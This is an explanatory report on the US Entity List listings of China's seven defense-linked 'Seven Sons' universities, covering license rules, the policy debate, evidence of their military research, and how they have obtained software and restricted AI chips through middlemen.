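# SASTIND-Linked Chinese Universities on the US Entity List

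## The universities, their listings and what a license requirement means

The Seven Sons of National Defense are seven Chinese public universities that specialize in engineering and do much of their research for China's defense industry. They are Beihang University (also known as Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics), Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Each developed around a branch of arms production. Beihang, Northwestern Polytechnical and the Nanjing aeronautics university became known for aircraft, Harbin Institute of Technology for spacecraft and missiles, and Harbin Engineering for ships and submarines. Beijing Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Science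 and Technology developed around ordnance.

All seven universities are on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send specified items without a license. The department added two of them in 2001 and five in 2020. A listing restricts goods, software and technology, but it does not forbid Americans to write a paper with a Beihang professor, because research meant for open publication generally falls outside the export rules. Under Section 1286 of a 2018 defense act, the Defense Department keeps a separate list for research it funds.

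### Who runs the universities

The Ministry of Education administers most of China's leading public universities, and provinces administer many others. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also handles telecommunications and industrial policy, administers the Seven Sons. The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), an agency within MIIT, plans and manages the defense industry. The Chinese government set up both bodies in 2008, and SASTIND took over from an older defense-industry commission that had run the seven universities.

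Neither SASTIND nor MIIT is part of the armed forces. MIIT answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, while the People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Central Military Commission. Unlike Beihang, the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, is one of the PLA's own universities. Harbin Engineering and Nanjing University of Science and Technology both descend from a military engineering institute that the PLA founded in Harbin in 1953, but they are now civilian institutions under a ministry.

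"SASTIND-supervised" is an even looser description. SASTIND also signs agreements with the Ministry of Education and provincial governments to jointly support dozens of other universities, usually by backing their defense-related departments and laboratories. These universities keep their original owners, and defense work may be only a small part of what they do. The phrase can therefore describe anything from a Seven Sons campus built around weapons engineering to a large general university with a few defense laboratories. Neither the phrase nor civilian ownership is a reliable guide to how much military research a university does.

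The Entity List also includes universities that MIIT does not run, such as Sichuan University and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. The University of Georgia's *Foreign Universities Listed as Parties of Concern by the Commerce Department* lists both under entries from 2012, with case-by-case review of license applications.

### How a university gets onto the list

The End-User Review Committee decides whether to add a university to the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. To add a university, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is taking part now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. *Addition of Entities to the Entity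 List* (2020), the December rule that added three of the seven universities, sets out this test. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

The committee can list an entity without proof that it broke the law, and can act on the risk of future conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (June 2020) added six entities, including the Chinese security-software company Qihoo 360, because the committee saw a significant risk that they would become involved in buying for military use. BIS does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments first, because Congress exempted these rules from that procedure. The June rule took effect on the day of publication, but goods already on their way under existing orders could still go through.

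The committee can add an entity by majority vote, but it must vote unanimously to remove or modify an entry. One department can therefore keep a university on the list even if all the others want it removed. Tightening an entry is also a modification, so every department had to agree each time BIS imposed stricter terms on a university already listed.

### What the license requirement does

Each entry has a column for the items that need a license and another for the policy under which BIS reviews applications. For the Seven Sons, the first column now covers all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on commercial and dual-use exports. Most ordinary products fall under EAR99, the class for items that no specific control entry covers. Exporters can normally ship EAR99 items to China without a license, but a US company needs one to sell Beihang even a laboratory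 stool.

The license requirement also applies to sales through a middleman. Under section 744.16 of the EAR, it applies whenever the listed entity is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediate or ultimate consignee, or end user. It covers shipments from the United States, reexports from third countries and transfers inside China. A German dealer selling an American-made instrument from stock to a listed university needs the same license as the manufacturer would.

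The review policy affects how likely BIS is to approve a license application. In a case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular item and its likely use. Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses, though it can still approve. BIS estimated in 2020 that the form takes 42.5 minutes to complete, so the review policy matters far more to an exporter than the paperwork.

Exporters also cannot use license exceptions for shipments to the seven universities. These exceptions are standing permissions to ship without applying for a license in defined situations, such as sending a replacement part for equipment that the exporter sold lawfully. A manufacturer that sold a microscope to one of the Nanjing universities in 2018 has therefore needed a license since December 2020 to ship a spare part for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also treats Entity List requirements as additional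 to any others in the EAR, so an item that already needed a license for China because of its technical characteristics has to pass both reviews.

The rules for companies that a university owns are less settled. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to foreign firms at least 50 percent owned by listed entities, but in November it suspended the change until November 9, 2026. An exporter dealing with a university spin-off has to check the current text of the rule as well as whether the company itself is listed.

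### How a university gets off the list

Any listed entity may ask to be removed by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons. The committee reviews the request, and a senior BIS official sends the entity a decision that is final within the agency.

Ben Gurion University in Israel shows that a university's removal request can succeed. Commerce listed it in February 1997, and BIS removed it in December 2020, in the same rule that added Beijing Institute of Technology and the two Nanjing universities. In the notice, BIS cited only the information in the request and the committee's review, so other universities could not learn from it what would persuade the committee.

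Israel is a close US partner, which limits the precedent, but Chinese entities have also come off the list. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the committee removed two Chinese companies, Jereh International and Yantai Jereh Oilfield Services, about three years after listing them. No member of the Seven Sons has been removed.

### The seven entries

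The table gives the terms on which each university joined the list, with the main changes since.

| University | Added | Stated reason | Items covered at first | Review policy at first | Main later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beihang | May 14, 2001 | No conduct described; missile-proliferation review standard | All items subject to the EAR | Case by case | Presumption of denial (in force by April 2026) |
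| Northwestern Polytechnical | May 14, 2001 | No conduct described; missile-proliferation review standard | All except EAR99 and classifications ending in "999" | Case by case | All items (2016); presumption of denial (2019); certain foreign-made items (2022) |
| Harbin Engineering | June 5, 2020 | Acquiring or trying to acquire US items for PLA programs | All items subject to the EAR | Presumption of denial | – |
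| Harbin Institute of Technology | June 5, 2020 | The same, plus seeking US technology for Chinese missile programs | All items subject to the EAR | Presumption of denial | Certain foreign-made items (2022) |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | December 18, 2020 | Acquiring or trying to acquire US items for PLA programs | All items subject to the EAR | Presumption of denial | Certain foreign-made items (2022) |
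| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | December 18, 2020 | Acquiring or trying to acquire US items for PLA programs | All items subject to the EAR | Presumption of denial | – |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | December 18, 2020 | Acquiring or trying to acquire US items for PLA programs | All items subject to the EAR | Presumption of denial | – |

The first two universities were listed when the concern was missiles. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (2001), a rule from the office that later became BIS, added twelve Chinese entities, most of them institutes and factories in aerospace and electronics. Officials were to review each license application and refuse it if the export would make a material contribution to missile proliferation. Other exports could in principle go ahead. Northwestern Polytechnical had the lighter terms of the two universities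 because it could still receive ordinary EAR99 goods without a license.

It lost that advantage in 2016 for a reason unrelated to its behavior. Another rule published the same day had moved certain encryption items from their specific control entries into EAR99, the residual category. Twelve Chinese entities whose listings excluded EAR99 items could then have bought those encryption items freely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016) closed the gap by extending all twelve listings to every item subject to the EAR. This was much broader than the problem required, because it imposed a license requirement on all EAR99 items to restrict some encryption products.

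Three years later, the 2019 rule that removed the two Jereh companies from the list also moved Northwestern Polytechnical to a harsher review policy, a presumption of denial. The change was one of 23 modified entries, many of them with new names or addresses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave no reason for it. Beihang has since moved to a presumption of denial too, according to Base's *Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (BUAA)*, a commercial site's copy of official screening data from April 2026, so descriptions of Beihang as subject to case-by-case review are out of date. The entry also names ten aliases, most of them branch institutes in cities such as Hangzhou, Qingdao and Shenzhen, so an exporter can no longer treat a Beihang institute outside Beijing as a separate customer.

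In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) attached a "footnote 4" to 28 Chinese entries, including those of Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical. The footnote extends US jurisdiction to certain products made abroad. Such a product needs a US license if it is made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them, and one of the 28 is a party to the deal. A license is also required if the product will be used to develop or produce any part or equipment that one of the 28 makes, buys or orders.

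BIS argued that it needed this because many supercomputer parts that rely on US technology are made outside the United States, and ordinary export controls do not cover them. The same is true of most advanced AI chips. Beihang, Harbin Engineering and the two Nanjing universities were not among the 28, and BIS did not explain why it selected some universities and not others. It described the grounds for 16 of the 28 original listings, but not for any of the three Seven Sons universities in the group.

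### The reasons BIS has published

In 2020, the committee listed the five universities for "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items in support of programs" of the PLA. For Harbin Institute of Technology alone, it added that the university "has sought to use U.S. technology for Chinese missile programs." It listed Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering first, then Beijing Institute of Technology and both Nanjing universities in December.

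This is an accusation about procurement. Officials did not cite supervision by MIIT or SASTIND as a ground in any of the notices that added the seven, or argue that a university belongs on the list because it trains engineers for the arms industry. People often give those reasons for restricting the Seven Sons, and they may well have influenced the committee.

BIS published almost none of the evidence behind the accusation. It named no product, supplier, date or PLA program for any of the five universities. The phrase "acquiring and attempting to acquire" does not specify which of them obtained something and which only tried. The 2001 notice gives even less detail about Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, and its review standard is the only indication of what worried officials.

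In both 2020 rules, the committee listed companies in the same sentence as the universities and on the same ground. One of them, Harbin Yun Li Da Technology and Development, has an address at 92 West Dazhi Street in Harbin, which is also an address of Harbin Institute of Technology. Another, Jiangsu Hengxiang Science and Education Equipment, was named alongside the Nanjing universities. BIS did not describe the companies' role, but these details suggest they may have been purchasing agents for the universities.

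BIS sometimes gives more detail. In the December 2020 rule, it linked Tianjin University to more than a dozen thefts of trade secrets from US companies and cited a 2015 indictment of five people on thirty counts. When it listed the National University of Defense Technology in 2015, it named two supercomputers that the university had built with US processors and said it believed they were used for nuclear weapons work. BIS most likely published less about the Seven Sons because those cases rest on intelligence or open investigations. The legal test requires the committee to have specific facts but does not require BIS to publish them. A notice with little detail is therefore only weak evidence that the case is weak, although it does mean that outsiders have to take the committee's word for it.

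### The separate rule on military end use

The Entity List is easy to confuse with another part of the EAR, section 744.21, which controls exports for military end use, meaning making, maintaining or operating military equipment. Whether that rule applies depends on what the exporter knows about the customer or the purpose, and for China it covers items listed in a supplement to the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security also publishes a Military End-User List of companies and institutes to which the rule applies, but even for those it requires a license only for the items in the supplement.

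The listings of the Seven Sons do not depend on military end use. A seller to Harbin Engineering needs a license even if the item is harmless and its purpose plainly civilian, because the university is on the Entity List. In June 2020, BIS included "military end-use" in its reasons for listing Qihoo 360 and cited section 744.21 against a Shanghai instrument dealer, but it used neither for the two Harbin universities.

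The military end-use rule adds little for direct sales to the seven universities, because every item sold to them already requires a license. It matters more for the many universities that SASTIND jointly supports but that are not on the Entity List. A US company can sell most ordinary goods to such a university without a license, but it must apply for one if it knows that an item in the supplement is for a weapons laboratory there.

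## The main views on restricting the universities

The Entity List entries for the Seven Sons apply to whole universities, so a missile laboratory and a language department face the same license requirement. Security analysts and members of Congress who favor broad restrictions regard each university as part of the defense industry. Some researchers who study Chinese universities would rather judge each project, person or field separately. The Chinese government rejects the restrictions altogether and accuses the United States of overextending the concept of national security to hold back Chinese science.

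### Part of the defense industry

Joske (2019) set out much of the evidence for the first view in *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a database of Chinese institutions' military and security links from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Joske argued that the Seven Sons are so closely integrated with the military that they are more accurately called defense universities than civilian ones. They describe themselves as part of the "defence system." All seven hold a university-wide credential for work on top-secret weapons and equipment. Hundreds of their scientists sit on PLA expert committees, and some work on fighter jet or aircraft carrier programs.

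The universities also see defense as part of their purpose. In 2017 the Communist Party secretary of Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that universities should "stand at the front line of military–civil fusion," the policy of linking China's military and civilian sectors so that each strengthens the other. The institute hosts at least ten major defense laboratories, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dozens of American universities maintain partnerships with Chinese military-linked entities*.

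A foreign supplier may not be able to recognize a university's defense laboratory. The PLA and SASTIND jointly supervise the most prestigious kind, the national defense science and technology key laboratories. Joske found that these often use the English name "national key laboratory," while others use the label "fundamental science" or present themselves as ordinary Ministry of Education laboratories. Even if the buyer is a civilian department and answers every question truthfully, a weapons researcher in the next building could use the same instrument a year later. With a license requirement for the whole university, the exporter doesn't have to guess which laboratories do defense work or who will eventually use the equipment.

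The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, extended the argument to research. In a 2020 report, it identified more than 250 published collaborations between US-based scholars and the seven universities, which it called integral to China's defense research and industrial base. According to *CHINA-US*, a digest by the Indian research center CCAS, Hoover concluded that helping China's military development is not in the US national interest. *Fox in the Henhouse*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, likewise puts partnerships with the Seven Sons among the most concerning the committee found.

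Joske himself wrote that much collaboration with Chinese universities benefits both sides, and he did not call for a general ban. He recommended better screening of visas and funding, and contracts that a foreign university could end if research turned toward military use. One can therefore accept his description of the Seven Sons without concluding that the United States should cut them off.

### Judging each project

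In *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Murphy (2024) accepted that working with these universities carries a heightened risk. But he questioned whether that risk justifies a blanket ban, even on work that is unrelated to defense, improves outsiders' understanding of China or produces advances that everyone can use. He suggested that American universities instead consider each project, the people involved and the field, since joint work in the social sciences and humanities, for example, should carry a very different risk from work on sensitive technology.

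This approach requires a way to distinguish people and projects with defense ties from those without them. *Open Gates* (2021), by the Washington nonprofit research group C4ADS, describes a method for identifying academics at Chinese universities who have ties to the defense industry. C4ADS intended it for foreign universities, companies and governments that want to avoid those academics but keep working with others. The method can find ties that appear in available records, but finding none does not prove that a professor does no secret work.

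Sorting by institution misses some military work in China, which extends well beyond the Seven Sons. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found that the PLA's suppliers include universities with no well-known defense links. They called for a "sophisticated, evidence-based approach" and warned that blanket restrictions on working with Chinese universities could disrupt productive partnerships and weaken American science.

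Murphy and C4ADS were concerned mainly with professional and research ties. For exports, the nearest equivalent is the case-by-case review that BIS once applied to Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical. This review partly addresses the worry about exporters, because a government official with access to intelligence makes the judgment instead of the company. But the official may also struggle to find out what happens inside a closed laboratory.

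### The Chinese government's objection

China's Ministry of Commerce objected on the day the United States added the two Harbin universities to the Entity List. It said Washington had repeatedly cited "so-called national security" and abused export controls, according to China Daily's *China opposes US expansion of export control list* (2020). The ministry made a similar complaint in July 2026, after the US Defense Department added Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and others to its separate list for research funding. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson accused Washington of having "overstretched the concept of national security" and put up discriminatory barriers.

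The best support for this complaint is the spread of the restrictions. In the same article, Zhou Mi, a senior researcher at a Chinese trade institute, pointed out that the Defense Department's additions went beyond the universities traditionally associated with defense. If a few defense contracts or laboratories justify a restriction, few strong Chinese engineering schools would escape one. Joske also acknowledged that many countries use universities to advance their armed forces, although he cited the scholar Lorand Laskai's view that China's effort is more ambitious than the American one.

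The charge of discrimination is a weaker objection to the American case than it may seem. Export controls are meant to deny help to particular foreign militaries, so they treat countries differently by design, and US officials can support them without believing that defense research at a university is improper. Objecting to American motives also does not address the Bureau of Industry and Security's accusation that Harbin Engineering acquired or tried to acquire US goods for PLA programs.

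Chinese officials also say that restrictions will fail. In June 2020, after the American maker of the engineering software MATLAB cut off the two Harbin universities, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that no sanction could stop China's technological development. CGTN's *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* reported her remarks and those of Xiang Ligang, the head of an industry association, who expected short-term inconvenience and thought the ban might help by forcing China to develop its own tools. These claims are hard to reconcile with the Commerce Ministry's warnings of serious harm to science. Both can be true only if most of the harm falls on individual researchers and international cooperation, and little on China's long-term progress.

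The universities have been more reserved than the government. A Harbin Institute of Technology spokesman said only that the university was investigating the software ban's impact and did not yet know how many students and subjects it would affect, according to a CCAS digest of a South China Morning Post report.

### How much of the universities' work is military

Research spending comes closest to a direct measure of the universities' defense work. Joske estimated that about half of the Seven Sons' research spending goes to defense. Harbin Institute of Technology spent 1.973 billion yuan (about A$400 million) on defense research in 2018, or 52 percent of its research budget, and Beihang's share was roughly 60 percent. Harbin's spending on defense research was close to the Australian government's entire budget for defense science and technology, which was just under A$469 million.

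These figures are about eight years old and predate five of the seven listings. ASPI updated its tracker in September 2025, and its *The 2025 expansion* (2025) describes new research rankings and details of partnerships with state defense companies, but neither shows what share of a budget is military. Murphy confirmed that MIIT funds all seven universities directly, but he could only assume that the sums were significant, given the ministry's size.

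The older figures give some support to both American views. If Harbin Institute of Technology spent 52 percent of its research budget on defense, it was very different from a general university with one or two weapons laboratories, but it also spent nearly half on other work.

#### Where the graduates go

*Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite Chinese universities. It found that state-owned defense companies had directly hired about 6,000 graduates from 29 of the universities, and that three quarters of these recruits came from the Seven Sons.

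The "three quarters" figure describes the companies' recruits, so it doesn't show that most Seven Sons graduates go to work on weapons. Three quarters of 6,000 is about 4,500 people, spread over seven large universities. Joske reported that more than 10,000 Seven Sons graduates join the defense research sector each year, just under 30 percent of those who find jobs, which implies at least 34,000 employed graduates a year. On that basis, the state defense companies hired around 13 percent of them.

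That is only a rough estimate, because it combines data from different years. Joske's 30 percent is higher, probably because he counted the whole defense system, while CSET counted only direct hires by state companies. On either count, most of the employed graduates took jobs elsewhere. Joske named the telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE among the top employers.

These averages combine degrees with very different rates of defense recruitment. CSET found that the defense companies recruit far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees, and Joske estimated that as many as half of the Seven Sons' PhD graduates go into defense work. Doctoral students are also the most likely to use specialized laboratory instruments and software. A restriction on research equipment therefore affects a group more likely to enter defense work than a restriction on undergraduate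 teaching would.

CSET's data cover only elite universities, so the Seven Sons' share of all defense recruitment in China is probably below three quarters. The data also count only direct hires, which leaves out graduates who joined a private supplier or moved into defense later. In 2024 CSET corrected the report to say that the Seven Sons belong to MIIT, not SASTIND, but this did not affect the employment figures.

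The same study shows how hard it is to separate military from civilian teaching. In 2018 and 2019, 13 US technology companies set up training programs with the Seven Sons, mostly to train teachers and develop courses in machine learning, big data and chip design. The partners included Chinese subsidiaries or joint ventures of Intel, Microsoft and the chip-design software company Synopsys. A chip design course is useful to both future Huawei engineers and future missile engineers, and CSET warned that the companies might be unintentionally helping China's military.

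#### Contracts with the military

McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, looked for direct sales to the armed forces. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find and sort the notices, and checked a sample by hand. They counted a contract as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, so the count included drones, simulators and data systems as well as AI models.

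All seven universities won contracts, 114 in total, or about 4 percent of the notices but more than a quarter of the 423 contracts that McFaul and colleagues attributed to research institutions. Northwestern Polytechnical won 33, the most of the seven, and Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology were also among the top 15 suppliers of any kind. Harbin Engineering won ten, including one to develop a model for reassigning missions within swarms of underwater drones. Nanjing University of Science and Technology won nine.

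Universities outside the Seven Sons also won contracts in these data. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which the Ministry of Education runs, won 15, more than Harbin Engineering or the Nanjing university. Tsinghua won seven, and East China Normal University, which ASPI's tracker rated as low risk, won five. A policy that covers only the Seven Sons would miss a good deal of the military's university research, although they remain unusually important as a group.

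The notices are better evidence of the kind of work these universities do for the PLA than of the amount. Among notices that gave a value, contracts with research institutions averaged about $161,000. At that average, 114 contracts would total about $18 million over two years. Harbin Institute of Technology alone spent many times that on defense research in 2018. The researchers had no access to classified contracts, lacked a set of notices from early 2023, and did not claim that their sample was representative.

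#### What the universities publish

For the Harvard paper, Murphy used Chinese documents, including university yearbooks and appointment notices, to work out how the government runs the Seven Sons. He then analyzed the universities' English-language science and engineering papers from 2013 to 2022, using Web of Science, a large database of journal articles.

The documents mostly support the first view. MIIT chooses vice presidents and takes part in appointing presidents and party secretaries. In 2016 SASTIND said that it concentrates its support for higher education on these seven universities, which it called "military engineering universities."

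The publications are harder to interpret. Electrical and electronic engineering was the largest field at six of the seven universities, and materials science was the largest at Northwestern Polytechnical. Only Harbin Engineering published heavily on ships and the ocean. Researchers in most of these fields do both civilian and military work, so a count of papers by field cannot show how much of the work is for defense. Someone following Murphy's advice to consider the field would clear a project in history or linguistics, but the Seven Sons' scientific work is concentrated in the fields where civilian and military research are hardest to separate.

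The database also leaves out secret work and papers in Chinese. Murphy noted that more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for confidential weapons research, much of which they would not publish. His case against a categorical ban therefore depends less on the publication data than on his judgment that the United States would lose too much useful research and talent.

The spending figures matter more for export controls than the job figures, because instruments and specialized software go mainly to laboratories. If about half of the research is still for defense, there is a fairly strong case for restricting laboratory equipment across a whole university, but a much weaker one for restricting a language department or an introductory programming class.

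People who agree on how closely the universities are tied to the military can still disagree about whether listing them works, since a university may be able to get the same software or chips through a middleman or do without them. They can also disagree about whether the United States should restrict joint research, which the Entity List mostly does not cover.

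## Whether the listings keep software and AI chips out

The listings have made it harder for the Seven Sons to get American products but have not stopped them. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, cut off the two Harbin universities within days of their listing, but Beihang obtained MATLAB through Chinese middlemen while it was on the list. Procurement notices also show that two of the universities contracted for AI chips that the United States has restricted since 2022. Because the quantities are small and the notices rarely prove delivery, much of the dispute is about how much a few chips matter.

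### MATLAB in Harbin and Beijing

Engineers use MATLAB to analyze data, simulate machines and design control systems. Harbin Institute of Technology learned the weekend after its June 2020 listing that it had lost the software, Lew and Xue reported in *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software*. Students at both Harbin universities lost access to it. According to CGTN, a user posted an email online in which MathWorks wrote that it was "prohibited from providing technical or customer support" because of new government regulations.

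Students told Lew and Xue that they had other options, including open-source software. GNU Octave, a free program, runs much MATLAB code with few changes, and free Python libraries cover most of the same mathematics. Simulink, the MathWorks tool for building control systems out of block diagrams, is harder to replace. A student can redo a homework assignment in Octave in an afternoon, but a team with a tested Simulink model of a flight controller has to rebuild and retest it. The cutoff therefore probably disrupted research groups more than classes, though nobody appears to have measured either effect.

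Beihang had been on the Entity List since 2001, yet Lew, in *Another Chinese school dodges US software export controls*, found tender documents showing that the university used third parties in China to download MATLAB. It also obtained Adobe's Creative Cloud through vendors and advertised a MATLAB course on its website. Kristine Pirnia, an American trade lawyer, told Lew that Beihang could have obtained the software legally only under a license. She thought it unlikely that BIS had issued one but would not draw a conclusion without the details.

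The two episodes differ mainly in who was selling. MathWorks could identify its Harbin customers and had a strong reason to obey American law. A Chinese vendor can buy a copy of the software in its own name and pass on the installation files, and the American developer may never learn who uses them.

### Two criminal cases

A US criminal case shows how a listed university can get software through another buyer. Jonathan Soong worked for a nonprofit that distributed US Army flight-control software under a contract with NASA, and his duties included checking customers against the Entity List. In May 2017, a Beihang representative suggested to him that a small company act as the buyer instead of the university. Soong then sent Beihang CIFER, a program that builds a model of an aircraft from flight-test data, and Beijing Rainbow Technical Development paid for it. He admitted all this in a plea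 agreement, according to BIS's *Castro Valley Resident Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting American Aviation Technology* (2023).

The court sentenced Soong to 20 months in prison and ordered him to pay $168,885 in restitution. BIS also barred him from taking part in US exports until April 2033. BIS's *Order Denying Export Privileges* classifies CIFER as EAR99, the category for ordinary goods. Soong could normally have sold it to an unlisted civilian buyer in China without a license, so the sale was a crime because Beihang was on the Entity List.

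Between July 2015 and December 2016, Shuren Qin, a Chinese businessman living in Massachusetts, had at least 60 hydrophones exported to Northwestern Polytechnical University without licenses. Hydrophones detect sound underwater and have uses in anti-submarine warfare. Qin hid the real customer from the American manufacturer and caused the US government to receive false information about the end user. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $20,000, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Illegal Exports to Northwestern Polytechnical University*, and he faced deportation proceedings after his sentence.

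Both universities obtained the products they sought, and both men pleaded guilty more than four years after their last known shipments. The listings still forced the buyers to find someone willing to lie and gave prosecutors a charge to bring. Two convictions cannot show how many similar sales went undetected or how many suppliers refused an order.

### Controls on the chip and controls on the buyer

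A Seven Sons university that wants an advanced AI chip faces two American controls. The first is based on the chip's capabilities. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send the most powerful processors to anyone in China, and for most of that time BIS has refused by default. This control has covered Nvidia's A100 from the start and the newer H200 since 2023. The second is the Entity List, which restricts sales to specific buyers and applies even to a modest graphics card shipped from the United States.

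The Entity List covers only items subject to American export rules, however, and a chip made in Taiwan is not automatically subject to them. Companies in China can legally sell a listed university some Nvidia products if they were made outside the United States, fall below the performance limits and contain few enough controlled American inputs, according to The Wire China, a business magazine. In 2023 analysts at CSET estimated that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no license for sale in China. This route is probably narrower for Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical, because their entries also cover certain foreign-made goods. Even so, an Nvidia product in a university's tender does not prove that anyone broke the law.

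#### What the H200 policy changed

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by moving exports of such chips to case-by-case review. Exporters must meet several conditions, including tests by an independent US laboratory. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for shipments from other countries and for transfers inside China, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

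The rule relaxed the control on the chip but did not change the Entity List. Alibaba can receive H200s under a license, but an application to send one to Beihang still faces a presumption of denial because Beihang is on the list. Alibaba also cannot freely resell its chips to Beihang, because the restrictions cover transfers inside China.

This arrangement relies on officials knowing who the approved customers are. In November 2026, Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing firm to assemble H200 servers, although the firm had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company. The report did not connect the firm to any of the Seven Sons, but a university with a willing middleman would benefit from the same weak vetting.

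Few H200s have reached China by this route compared with the number approved. BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, describes records labeled "Approved, not shipped." Beijing has restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. It then stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive gave no reason.

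In December 2026, American policy allows H200 sales to vetted companies, but Nvidia is making no such sales. If it resumed them, the Seven Sons would be poor candidates for a license.

### What the procurement records show

Most evidence about chips at these universities comes from Chinese procurement notices. A tender shows that a university tried to buy something, and an award shows that it chose a supplier, but neither proves that a working chip arrived.

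Baptista (2026), reporting for Reuters in March, checked public tender documents from 2025 and early 2026 and found that four Chinese universities, including Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang, had bought servers made by the American company Super Micro that contained restricted chips. Two more universities had sought similar machines without a confirmed purchase. Baptista could not establish how the servers reached China. One of the restricted chips, the A100, dates from 2020, so some of the chips may have entered China before the 2022 controls, which would make them weaker evidence of recent smuggling.

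In June, Bloomberg found at least seven universities with military or defense ties seeking H200s, including Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical. It could not tell whether any had obtained them and found no evidence of export violations. It also found more than 25 universities and laboratories that were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, but the records it used go back to 2011, long before the chip controls. Several blacklisted institutions say on their websites that they use the older chips. These statements are better evidence of possession than a tender, but they don't show when or how the institutions bought the chips.

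In July, The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with a government procurement database. Nineteen partners had won bids since 2022 to supply five of the Seven Sons. One of them, the Suzhou branch of the server company Amax, had won contracts worth more than $1 million from four of the universities since 2023. The branch's parent company says it is headquartered in California. Not all of the awards involved Nvidia products, and Nvidia replied that joining its partner network does not mean a company receives products from it.

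The table lists the specific requests and purchases that these reviews tie to the Seven Sons. No delivery is confirmed for any of them.

| University | Equipment | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Super Micro system with eight A100s | Contracted; July 2025 notice reports it as procured | Baptista |
| Beihang | Super Micro workstation with four A100s | Contracted; March 2026 notice reports it as procured | Baptista |
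| Beihang | Rented use of H200s | Sought | Bloomberg |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Rented use of H200s | Sought | Bloomberg |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Servers for drone data, with chips matching Nvidia specifications | Sought | The Wire China |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Servers with chips matching Nvidia specifications, about $480,000 | Contracted | The Wire China |

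The largest count of chips comes from C4ADS (2026), which reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. This count is limited evidence about the Seven Sons, because none of the four examples in the accompanying fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), involves a Seven Sons university. One example is a tender for 12 chips that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded, so the total may include chips that a buyer had only sought.

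C4ADS argued that its count almost certainly understates the flow of chips, because it covers about six months and includes only chips named in the documents. Sellers often put the chips inside large orders for many products, which makes them harder to find. Military buyers can also hide their names or keep a purchase out of public records. However, a count based on notices can also include purchases that never happened.

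Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in buying advanced Nvidia chips. He concluded that export controls had caused friction and shortages but had not stopped the Chinese military from getting the chips. His study covers far more than the Seven Sons and does not separate the effect of the Entity List from that of chip controls.

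#### Renting instead of buying

A university can also use a chip without owning it. Beihang's cybersecurity school sought a supplier to rent it H200-level computing power, according to Reuters, in a tender that may be the same one Bloomberg found. Chinese institutions increasingly rent time on servers with banned chips because they then don't have to import anything. BIS wrote its export rules mainly for shipments, so they are poorly suited to rentals.

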